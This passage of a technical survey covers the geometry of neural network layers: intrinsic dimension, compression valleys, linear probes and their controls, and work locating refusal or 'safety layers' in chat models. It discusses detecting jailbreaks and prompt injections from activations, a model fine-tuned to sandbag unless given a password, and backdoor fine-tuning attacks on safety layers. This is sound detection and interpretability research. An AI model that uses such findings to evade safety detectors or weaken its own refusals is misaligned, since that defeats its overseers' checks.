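They measured the last hidden layer separately, with about 2,000 images from all categories. Its dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in the older AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension tended to make fewer mistakes on new images. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error, which is how often the correct label is missing from a network's five best guesses, was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. The networks came from only three families, and better networks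 differ in many other ways, so this correlation cannot show that compression causes accuracy.

Training affects how intrinsic dimension changes across layers. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension was almost the same at every layer. In a small network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels for handwritten digits, it rose over the second half of the layers, whereas it fell there when the same network was trained on the correct labels.

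The early rise in intrinsic dimension may occur because the early layers discard irrelevant variation. The researchers added a large random amount of brightness to each digit image, equal across all its pixels. This stretched the input cloud along a single direction and lowered its estimated dimension from about 13 to 3. In a network trained on these images, the dimension rose and then fell across the layers, although the original network had not shown the rise. The early layers had presumably removed the brightness differences, which exposed the other variation.

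### Transformers trained without labels

Valeriani and colleagues found a similar expansion and compression in transformers that learn by predicting parts of their input. They averaged the token vectors for each input and ran TwoNN on the averages. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, dimension peaked at about 20 in the model with 35 million parameters, 25 in the one with 650 million and 32 in the one with 3 billion. It then fell to a plateau of 5 to 7 before rising again near the output. In Image GPT, dimension peaked between 25 and 32. In the two larger models, it then fell to a minimum of about 22 at 40% of the network's depth, followed by a second, less pronounced peak.

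Valeriani and colleagues linked the low-dimensional layers to meaning. For each image, they computed the fraction of its 30 nearest neighbours in the same category. In the largest Image GPT, this fraction was highest, at 0.35, around the minimum in intrinsic dimension. For proteins, the corresponding score for distant evolutionary relationships was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. The researchers proposed using the minimum to choose a layer when labels are scarce.

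### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about language models. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have 32 layers. They took 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection, kept the activation at the last token of each extract, and applied GRIDE to sets of 10,000 activations. The scale k was usually about 32, and halving or doubling it made little difference.

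Intrinsic dimension had a broad peak in all five models. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the output. When the researchers shuffled the words of the source texts, dimension stayed low throughout. In Pythia, whose earlier versions are public, the peak was absent before training and grew during training.

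To find out what the peak meant, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer. Accuracy at recovering a sentence's length fell sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy at detecting swapped words, implausible words and reversed clauses reached its maximum, or came close, within the peak. The same was true of two practical tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and detecting toxic comments. OPT is the most useful case because its peak and the improvement in its classifiers both came about ten layers later than in the other models.

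Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and average surprisal, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 0.65. But this came from 15 combinations of five models and three collections of text, so the observations are not independent.

Accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak, so the peak marks roughly where abstract information becomes available to a classifier, and many later layers would work equally well. Toxicity detection is the closest of these tasks to safety, and one would expect the same result for any property that depends on understanding the sentence.

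Cheng and colleagues found good representations within the peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues found them after it. The two studies used different models, data and tests. A trained classifier can use a feature that has little effect on the distances between points, but a nearest-neighbour score improves only once that effect is large, which may happen several layers later. Valeriani and colleagues also averaged over tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these choices explain part of the difference, but nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

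### Whether the estimates are dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection to all these profiles in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. The true dimension of a cloud cannot rise from one layer to the next, because nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can lower the dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a line, but cannot raise it. The problem is worse for language models, because prompts are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, so their activations form a set of isolated points, whose dimension is zero.

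Schulte and Rügamer traced the rising estimates to changes in neighbour distances in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia extracts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours all grew by similar amounts. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, and both distances increase by 5, their ratio μ falls from 1.2 to 1.03, and the estimate from that point, 1/ln μ, rises from 5.5 to about 30.

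They also found that matrix entropy followed nearly the same curve as GRIDE, rising in early layers and falling in later ones. They conclude that the profiles mainly show how variance spreads across linear directions. This conclusion doesn't fit well with the older results on VGG-16, where the number of principal components had much the same profile with trained and random weights, but the TwoNN profile did not. At least one linear measure therefore misses an effect of training that TwoNN detects.

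The theorem concerns neighbourhoods that shrink towards zero size, whereas the estimators use the actual spacing of a few thousand points. Their profiles are still reproducible descriptions of a cloud at that spacing, but a rise from 10 to 40 does not mean that a layer has added 30 variables, and researchers looking for the layer that adds harmfulness should not read it that way.

### The compression valley

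Other research reports that language models compress their representations in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension. These findings are compatible because the studies analyse different sets of points and measure them differently.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) computed matrix entropy over all the tokens in each of about 7,500 mathematics questions. They tested six models, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. Entropy dropped steeply in the middle layers and recovered near the end, a pattern called the compression valley.

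The cause was a single token. Chat and text-completion software usually places a marker at the start of the text, and the activation at this marker grew to 1,000 or even 10,000 times its earlier length. Researchers call such values massive activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that

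σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The leading direction's share of the total is therefore at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

In a prompt of 1,000 tokens where the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, M is 1,000,000 and R is 999. Even if α is zero, one direction accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total and the entropy is close to zero. The other 999 vectors could be spread over hundreds of directions without visibly changing either figure.

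The same token would raise the TwoNN estimate by only about 0.1 per cent. It is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other token, and its own two nearest neighbours are almost equally distant from it, so its ln μ is about zero.

The researchers confirmed the explanation by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the initial marker in Llama-3-8B. The massive activation did not form, and entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to about 0.02. The intervention also eliminated attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to direct most of their attention to the first token. In models that build up the massive activation in several stages, the valley disappeared only after the researchers removed every stage.

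In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) also examined the tokens within each prompt, but used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension. In 2,244 extracts of 1,024 tokens each, the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

| Points in the cloud | Measure | Profile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
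| Last tokens of many prompts | GRIDE | Peak, lower for shuffled text | Cheng and colleagues |
| Last tokens of many prompts | Matrix entropy | Early rise, later fall | Schulte and Rügamer |
| All tokens of one prompt | GRIDE | Peak, higher for shuffled text | Viswanathan and colleagues |
| All tokens of one prompt | Matrix entropy | Valley in the middle layers | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |

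The valley appears only when the cloud includes the first token and the measure weights that token in proportion to its squared length. A cloud made from the last tokens of many prompts excludes the first token.

The effect of shuffling text also depends on which points are measured. Within one passage, shuffling raises the intrinsic dimension because it weakens the connection between tokens that share a subject, which otherwise keeps them in relatively few dimensions. Across many prompts, it lowers the dimension, which depends on how much the model extracts from each prompt, because the model can extract little from scrambled text.

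The valley is also a poor guide to safety behaviours because each model develops its massive activation at a fixed layer, whatever the input. In Pythia 410M this is always layer 5. Entropy drops at the same layer for mathematics questions as for harmful requests, so the drop cannot show where the model recognises that a request is harmful.

### Detecting malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues then used intrinsic dimension to detect malicious prompts before Llama 3 8B wrote anything. They ran each prompt through the model, computed the GRIDE dimension of its tokens at every layer, and gave these values to a linear classifier, which labelled the prompt malicious or benign. The prompts came from three public datasets, with 3,000 of each kind, and were all between 500 and 1,000 tokens long.

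The classifier was right 90 to 94 per cent of the time. Two safety models that take the prompt's text as input, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored between 52 and 80 per cent. The comparison gives the classifier an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same datasets, while the safety models applied their own general definitions of unsafe content.

Performance was usually worse on short prompts, because fewer tokens make the estimate noisier. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications by prompt length, in tokens.

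| Dataset | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 | 500–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 79 | 85 | 87 | 91 | 97 | 94 |
| Jailbreak | 60 | 68 | 59 | 68 | – | 92 |
| Attack | 89 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 97 | 90 |

A plain harmful question may have only 15 tokens, far too few for this method. The method suits long jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide a harmful request in role-play or elaborate instructions to get past a model's training.

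Prompt length cannot explain all the results in the table. On the Jailbreak dataset, accuracy rises from 68 per cent just below 500 tokens to 92 per cent above it, while the accuracy of another detector, based on the entropy of the tuned lens's predictions at each layer, falls from 98 to 65 per cent. The mix of prompts may differ between the length bands, and the results for this dataset look unstable.

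It is also unclear what the classifier detects. The benign examples in the Attack dataset were ordinary extracts from the Pile, such as articles and code, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing instructions from documents. Dimension also rises with surprisal in all four models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested, so a prompt can stand out because its text is hard to predict. The entropy detector reached 96 and 98 per cent on the other two datasets, which fits this explanation. Prompt length could also have helped, because the number of tokens affects the dimension estimate. The team cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens in its earlier experiments to avoid this bias, but the prompts in the detection test varied in length.

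Classifiers trained on the Malicious or Attack dataset transferred well to the other datasets, which is some evidence for a more general signal. A stricter test would compare harmful and harmless prompts of the same length, style and predictability.

As the researchers gave the classifier more layers, starting with the first few, its accuracy on the Attack dataset rose quickly and passed 85 per cent by the middle layers. This shows how much of the network one must run to flag these prompts. It does not identify a layer that determines whether the model refuses, because the labels record only where a prompt came from. Llama might refuse some of the malicious prompts and answer others, but both would have the same label. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which detects jailbreaks from entropy across layers, likewise does not address whether a jailbreak succeeds.

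### Topological compression

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology to measure the shape of a set of points. The method connects any two points closer than some distance ε, then gradually increases ε. As ε grows, separate points join into clusters, clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the values of ε at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. If merging happens only at large ε, the points are far apart.

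Fay and colleagues compared clean inputs with prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads while doing another task. They took the activation at the last token of each input in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The activations for injected inputs were generally more spread out and formed fewer but longer-lasting loops. They call this topological compression. The name refers to the simpler structure and is unrelated to the compression valley.

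A classifier using these summaries separated clean from injected inputs perfectly at all five layers tested in Mistral 7B, from layer 1 to layer 32. But it classified groups of 4,096 activations, and averaging over that many makes even a slight difference obvious. The groups must also have overlapped, because the researchers drew 64 for each condition, which would require about 262,000 separate activations, and the dataset has only a little over 62,000 examples. Some activations therefore probably appeared in both training and test groups.

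Perfect accuracy at every layer also gives no reason to prefer one of them. One standard linear classifier on single activations already scored 99.5 per cent at layer 1, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. The score is presumably that high because the injected inputs contain different words.

Fay and colleagues tested a second condition, closer to deception. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to hide their abilities, or "sandbag", unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama, loops generally formed at larger distances when the model sandbagged, as they had for injections. In Mistral this held only at the earlier layers and reversed from layer 16 on. The pattern is less universal than the injection results suggest. A trained habit that depends on a password is also a weak substitute for strategic deception.

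They also propose a way to find informative layers without labels. For each pair of consecutive layers in Mistral 7B, they plotted every neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in the next and measured the loops in the plot. Layers where this measure varied most across all inputs tended to be those where clean and injected inputs differed most, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the variance across a mixed sample includes the difference between its clean and injected inputs. The sample must also contain many injections for the method to work.

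The result most relevant to refusal is in an appendix, where the researchers grouped injections by whether the model executed, refused or ignored them. For each input, they took the change in the last token's activation from a baseline, found its 30 nearest neighbours, and calculated the ratio of the variance outside the leading direction to the variance along it. Around the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, this ratio was higher for executed and ignored injections than for clean inputs, and lower for refused ones.

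Here the geometry differs between refused and executed injections. The researchers suggest that the model routes refused requests into a compressed region. A simpler possibility is that refusals begin with much the same words, so the activations just before them are alike. The refused injections may also have differed in content, for instance by being more blatantly harmful. In either case, the middle layers could reflect a decision made earlier. Patching activations from refused injections into executed ones, one layer at a time, would help distinguish these explanations.

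## How linear separability changes across layers

Similarity indices and intrinsic dimension can both miss a small yes-or-no feature such as harmfulness. Measuring linear separability tests for such a feature directly but, unlike the earlier measures, requires labelled inputs. Two groups of activations are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in higher dimensions) can divide them.

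### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe gives each activation h a score:

s = w·h + b

The usual way to choose w and b is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and minimises

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The last term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting. The network itself stays fixed throughout.

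The analyst trains a separate probe at every layer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses the standard method of splitting the examples into five parts, training on four, scoring the probe on the fifth, and rotating until each part has been the test set. The layer with the highest average score is the "best layer".

The layer where linear separability peaks is often less certain than it looks. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to classify medical answers as correct or incorrect at every second layer of four language models. A median of eight layers, about half of those tested, had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's.

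Picking the layer with the highest score also inflates that score. If 16 layers were equally good and each score had an independent error of about 0.03, the highest would be about 0.05 too high on average. Real errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same examples, so the inflation is smaller. Scoring the chosen layer on a fresh test set avoids it.

### AUROC and the threshold

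Most researchers score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while a fixed threshold fails. Suppose three harmful prompts score 2, 3 and 4, and three harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1. A threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. If users then start writing in a different style, which shifts every activation by the same vector c, every score changes by w·c. When w·c is 5, the harmful prompts score 7, 8 and 9 and the harmless ones 2, 3 and 4. AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of 0 now flags all six prompts.

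Mishra and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 500 exam questions as textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775, which fell by about 0.10 on the other styles. But in one model, the best cut-off for the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

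A few labelled examples can correct a shifted threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed video-language models for whether they had seen enough of a video to answer a question. Where the proportion of positive cases had changed, refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos recovered 92.7 per cent of the accuracy lost relative to the best possible threshold. But changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks examples poorly. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), probes moved to a new benchmark had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark.

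### Fisher ratio and Cohen's d

One can also measure separation without training a classifier. Project the activations onto a chosen direction, often the difference in means, so that each becomes a single number. Cohen's d is the gap between the two class averages in units of the spread within each class:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

A Fisher-type ratio instead gives the share of the total scatter that lies between the classes. If B is the scatter between the class means and W is the scatter within the classes, the ratio is

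B / (B + W)

*TopoSteer* (2026) describes how LayerNavigator, a method for choosing steering layers, uses this ratio as part of its score.

Along a given direction, these measures contain much the same information. For two normally distributed classes of equal size and variance, the Fisher ratio is d²/(d² + 4), and AUROC is the standard normal distribution function evaluated at d/√2.

| Cohen's d | Fisher ratio | AUROC |
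|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

The difference in means and a probe give different results when their directions differ. Suppose one coordinate has a gap of 10 between the class means and a standard deviation of 10, while another has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in means points almost entirely along the first coordinate, where d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) is about 1. A probe can put its weight on the second, where d is 10.

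This may explain a result in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026), which compared social media posts about self-harm with other posts. On one dataset, a probe on Gemma-3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.969, but d along the difference in means was only 1.18, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80. In Llama 3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, d peaked at layer 14 while the probe kept improving until layer 27, so an analyst looking for "the self-harm layer" would pick a different layer depending on the measure.

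Some layer profiles use a cruder version of Cohen's d. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) divides the distance between the class means by the total spread across all directions. If the means are 4 apart along one direction and the standard deviation is 1 in each of 4,096 directions, Cohen's d along that direction is 4, but this measure is 4/√4096, or about 0.06. The measure would rise if a layer reduced variation in irrelevant directions, even if the classes were no easier to tell apart.

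### Image classifiers

The method comes from research on vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes on each block of ResNet-50 to predict which of a thousand categories an image belonged to. The probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 94 per cent after the first block and 31 per cent after the last.

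A layer cannot add information about the image that was missing from its input, but Alain and Bengio argue that it can change how easy the information is to use. They compare a picture of a lion with the same file printed as a list of hexadecimal codes. Both contain the same information, but a person can easily recognise the lion only in the picture.

Part of the improvement may have come from the measurement, because probes on later blocks had more inputs, which can make it easier to separate the classes. To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 numbers per image in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last. Transformers avoid this problem because they have the same width at every layer.

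Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, asked which changes in the point clouds make them easier to separate. They treated all the activations for one kind of object as a single cloud, or manifold. Suppose a layer of N neurons contains P manifolds, and each whole manifold is randomly labelled plus or minus. As P grows, the probability that some hyperplane has all the plus manifolds on one side and all the minus manifolds on the other falls from near one to near zero. The manifold capacity is the ratio P/N at which this change occurs.

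The capacity is 2, its maximum, when every cloud shrinks to a single point, and 2/M when each cloud consists of M unrelated points. With 50 images per object, it therefore lies between 0.04 and 2. Clouds are easier to separate when they are smaller and have fewer dimensions, and when their centres are less correlated.

In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the clouds' dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output. Their radius, relative to the distance between their centres, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. When the clouds included every image of each object, capacity rose about tenfold from the level of random points, mostly in the last layers. Capacity rose very little in an untrained network with the same architecture. Randomly reassigning images to objects removed the increase.

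These networks learned to predict the same categories that the probes and clouds used. Their final layer is a linear classifier, so training forces the categories apart by that point. A language model is not trained to separate inputs by most of the properties an analyst might label, so the separability of those properties need not rise steadily with depth.

### Language models

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), by Mamou, Le and colleagues, measured manifold capacity in BERT and similar models. BERT learns by predicting masked words. At masked positions, capacity rose with depth for the missing word, its part of speech and several other categories, but it fell at visible words. The input already identifies a visible word, so the clouds start far apart, and later layers mix in information from the rest of the sentence.

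The same paper shows that a probe's layer profile can depend on how much training data it gets. The researchers trained part-of-speech classifiers on visible words. Accuracy rose across the layers when they used 80 per cent of the data for training, but fell when they used 10 per cent. Two analysts could therefore draw opposite conclusions about depth from the same activations.

Capacity research on recent language models is still limited. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) asked Ministral 3 8B Reasoning to evaluate 256 nested logical expressions, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", one step at a time. At each point in the written reasoning, they grouped the activations by whether a given step's answer was true or false.

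The capacity for a step's answer rose just before the model wrote that answer, starting in layers 13 to 15 and reaching all layers at the last token before it. Capacity then fell almost to the random baseline, and rose again, less strongly, when a later step depended on the result. Probes could still recover the answer more than 90 per cent of the time during the two steps after the answer, even though capacity had fallen. The pattern was similar in other models and in a task written in ordinary prose.

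Chun and colleagues conclude that probes detect information the model has kept, while capacity detects information it has prepared for use. That is plausible, but the measurements are correlational. Capacity also depends on a feature's size relative to the rest of the activation cloud, whereas a probe can use a small feature if it is reliable. Capacity may therefore fall because the answer's representation has become small relative to newer information. Under either explanation, the most informative layer depends on the token, so measurements at one position only partly locate the computation.

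Some layer-by-layer profiles of linear separability do not show where a property is computed. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained probes to identify the input language in six models. The probes scored above 90 per cent at every layer after the initial embedding.

### Why perfect separation is cheap

Suppose an analyst records 500 prompts at one layer of Llama-2-7B and labels them by coin toss. A probe that fits these labels exactly must satisfy 500 equations, one per prompt:

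w·hᵢ = yᵢ, with yᵢ = 1 or −1

The probe has 4,096 unknown weights, one for each entry in an activation. If the activations are linearly independent, the weights can fit any set of labels exactly. The probe will then separate the training prompts perfectly at every layer, whether the labels mark harmfulness or are random.

Cover's theorem, a result from 1965, extends this to larger samples. It assumes general position, which roughly means that the points have no special alignments. For n points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

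C(n, d) = 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

where C(n − 1, k) inside the sum is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. If n is at most d, the total is 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. At n = 2d it is exactly half of them. So even with 8,192 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, a random labelling has an even chance of being separable.

A low intrinsic dimension does not prevent this, because a curved cloud of points can still extend in many linear directions, and slight noise is enough to make the points independent.

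Only accuracy on new examples is therefore informative. A probe that has memorised labels assigned by coin toss will score about 0.5 on new examples. The training and test sets also have to be split so that information doesn't leak between them. Mishra and colleagues kept the correct and incorrect versions of each medical fact together, so that no fact appeared in both sets.

### Controls for what a probe has learned

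Held-out accuracy rules out memorisation, but the probe may have learned the wrong property. If all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are statements, a probe that only detects question marks will do well on new examples from the same collection. Researchers use several controls to check for this.

Retraining the probe on shuffled labels and testing it again can reveal overfitting and some kinds of leak. The shuffled probes of Mishra and colleagues averaged 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This test cannot show whether the original probe relies on the question marks, because shuffling breaks their link with the labels too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions instead, which also scored near 0.5 at every layer. This test is even easier to pass, because almost any direction fitted to a real difference in the text would beat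 a random one.

A **bag-of-words baseline** is a classifier that uses only the word counts in the prompt. If it matches the probe, the probe gives no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. Other simple text features can also serve as baselines. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, where surface features gave an AUROC of 0.651 and probes on hidden states gave about 0.72 to 0.78. The activations added roughly 0.1, which is a more useful figure than the probe's distance from chance (0.5). Another baseline is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and measure the probability of "Yes". On the two larger models that Mishra and colleagues tested, this worked about as well as the probe.

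**An untrained or earlier model.** A network with random weights still passes on its input in a scrambled form that a probe can often use. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network reduced probe error from 8 to 2 per cent. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself shows which stage of training produced a signal. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a robot-control model for how much of a task remained. They could also read this, less accurately, from the vision-language model it was built on, which had seen no robot data. For safety behaviours, the natural comparison is with the base model before alignment.

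The strictest control uses matched prompts, which differ only in the property of interest. The robot probe had predicted progress with an R² of 0.95. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, so that the robot was making no progress on its task, the prediction barely changed. The probe was apparently using only the images. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes for risky requests had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad comparison, but only 0.70 to 0.86 when separating 70 harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

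Matching examples within one dataset can still leave features peculiar to that dataset. The medical probes' AUROC fell by 0.21 on a second collection of exam questions, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the style of the first collection made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned how one set of examiners writes wrong answers.

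### Three reasoning modes or three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how convincing a confounded result can look in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation, represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation).

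The researchers took 250 problems for each of three kinds of reasoning, using a different benchmark for each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a probe at every layer to predict the kind of reasoning. Accuracy on held-out problems was near chance in the early layers and rose steadily to 100 per cent at layer 32.

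At layer 32, the researchers estimated an intrinsic dimension of 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction, using only problems the model had answered correctly. The three clouds of points barely overlapped, and a permutation test with 5,000 label shuffles gave p < 0.0002. These results could easily be read as evidence that layer 32 is where the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning.

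But each kind of reasoning came from one benchmark, so the labels for reasoning and source were identical. A probe for the source therefore also scored 100 per cent. The benchmarks differ in subject, wording and layout, and αNLI has two answer options where the others have four. The permutation test could not detect this problem, because it tests only whether the labels are related to the activations. The differences in dimension could also come from the different texts.

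Sahoo and colleagues then tried to control for format. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options could not be the whole explanation. Next, they used regression to predict each activation from its source, number of options and response length, and subtracted the prediction. Probes on the remainder scored about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3 per cent.

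This step cannot support the paper's conclusion that format entirely explains the separation. Removing the source also removes the kind of reasoning, because the two labels are the same. The regression gives the three classes nearly equal means, and a logistic probe cannot separate classes with equal means. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the kinds of reasoning perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and response length. They do establish that the original probe cannot distinguish reasoning from format.

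They also compared the model's written reasoning in each answer with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description was that of the intended kind 42.5 per cent of the time. They treat this as only slightly above chance, but with several hundred answers it is about five standard errors above. The reasoning may therefore have differed somewhat between benchmarks, though differences in subject could produce the same result.

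Finally, they steered the model at layer 32 along the difference in means between two kinds of reasoning, and tested it on up to 15 problems it had previously got wrong. It solved 40.0 per cent of them, against an average of 31.7 per cent when steered equally strongly along 20 random directions. Five random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The experiment therefore found no evidence that this direction affects reasoning, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect, because the difference on 15 problems is about one extra correct answer.

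Sahoo and colleagues propose a better test, which would compare kinds of reasoning within a single benchmark. Safety researchers have the same problem when they take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another.

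## Where refusal becomes visible in the layers

Researchers usually look for refusal by running harmful and harmless prompts through a chat model and comparing the activations at each layer. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* and concluded that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model, which they called safety layers, are mostly responsible for distinguishing malicious requests from ordinary ones. Researchers using other measurements have since pointed to layers everywhere from the first to the last.

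### The safety-layers procedure

The chat template ends every prompt with the same token. In the models Li and colleagues tested, the vector at that token is identical for all prompts when it enters the first layer. Any later difference comes from information that attention adds from the request.

The researchers computed the cosine similarity between these vectors at every layer for pairs of prompts. Baek's seminar slides on the paper list three kinds of pair: two normal prompts, two malicious prompts, and one of each. If a model treated malicious prompts like any others, a normal–malicious pair would be about as similar as a normal–normal pair at every layer. In all four chat models, a clear gap between the similarities of these two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. The researchers also expressed the gap as an angle. For example, average cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 correspond to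 angles of about 26° and 37°, a gap of 11°.

The point where the curves diverge suggests where the safety layers begin. Their end is harder to locate because the residual stream carries the difference forward, so the curves can stay apart long after the layers stop adding to that difference.

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the boundaries using over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request that sounds dangerous. For example, some models refuse to answer "How to kill the process?", a question about software. They multiplied weights in a candidate band of layers by a factor α greater than 1 and measured how many harmless requests the model refused. Then they extended the band by one layer and measured again. If over-refusal rose, they counted the new layer as part of the band, because a layer with little influence on safety should dilute the effect of the others. Setting α below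 1 made the models less safe.

Baek gives the final bands as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, 6–11 in Gemma-2b-it and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini and the two Llama models have 32 layers each, so their bands lie in the first half of the network. Gemma-2b has 18 layers, and its band runs from a relative depth of 0.33 to 0.61.

The researchers then froze the safety layers and fine-tuned the rest of each model. They used ordinary training data in one experiment and three kinds of attack in the others, including openly harmful examples and a backdoor. The models gave far fewer harmful replies than when all their layers were fine-tuned, and performed about as well on the intended task. Baek cautions that the paper covers few models, relies on a small proprietary dataset of 721 items, and includes no tests against strong and diverse jailbreaks. The result is also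 weak evidence about where the model computes refusal, because in the backdoor experiment by Liu and colleagues, freezing even the supposedly unimportant layers gave some protection.

### What the gap could mean

Malicious prompts use different words from normal ones, which could produce a gap on its own. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the models' pre-trained versions, which have had no chat or safety training. (Phi-3's developer has not released a pre-trained version.) The pre-trained models processed the same words but did not show the same pattern, so the researchers concluded that safety alignment creates the safety layers.

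The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. A pre-trained model has never learned to begin a reply after the template's last token, so it is unlikely to collect the meaning of the request there. Chat training could change that even if it included no refusals. A better control would be a model trained to follow instructions but without any examples of refusal.

Some evidence suggests that these layers have a more general function. The largest CKA changes that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B-Chat fall inside the safety band of layers 6–14, even though they measured CKA on ordinary prompts. Their edits at layer 12 also affected the format of the answers. Both groups may have found the layers that determine what kind of reply a chat model gives, including whether it refuses.

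The scaling experiment is stronger evidence of a link to refusal because it changes the model's behaviour, but it counts only refusals. Amplifying a band of layers disrupts everything those layers do, so the model might refuse more often for reasons unrelated to detecting danger. One could check for this by measuring how much the same scaling damages the model's answers to plainly harmless questions.

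### Harmfulness and refusal

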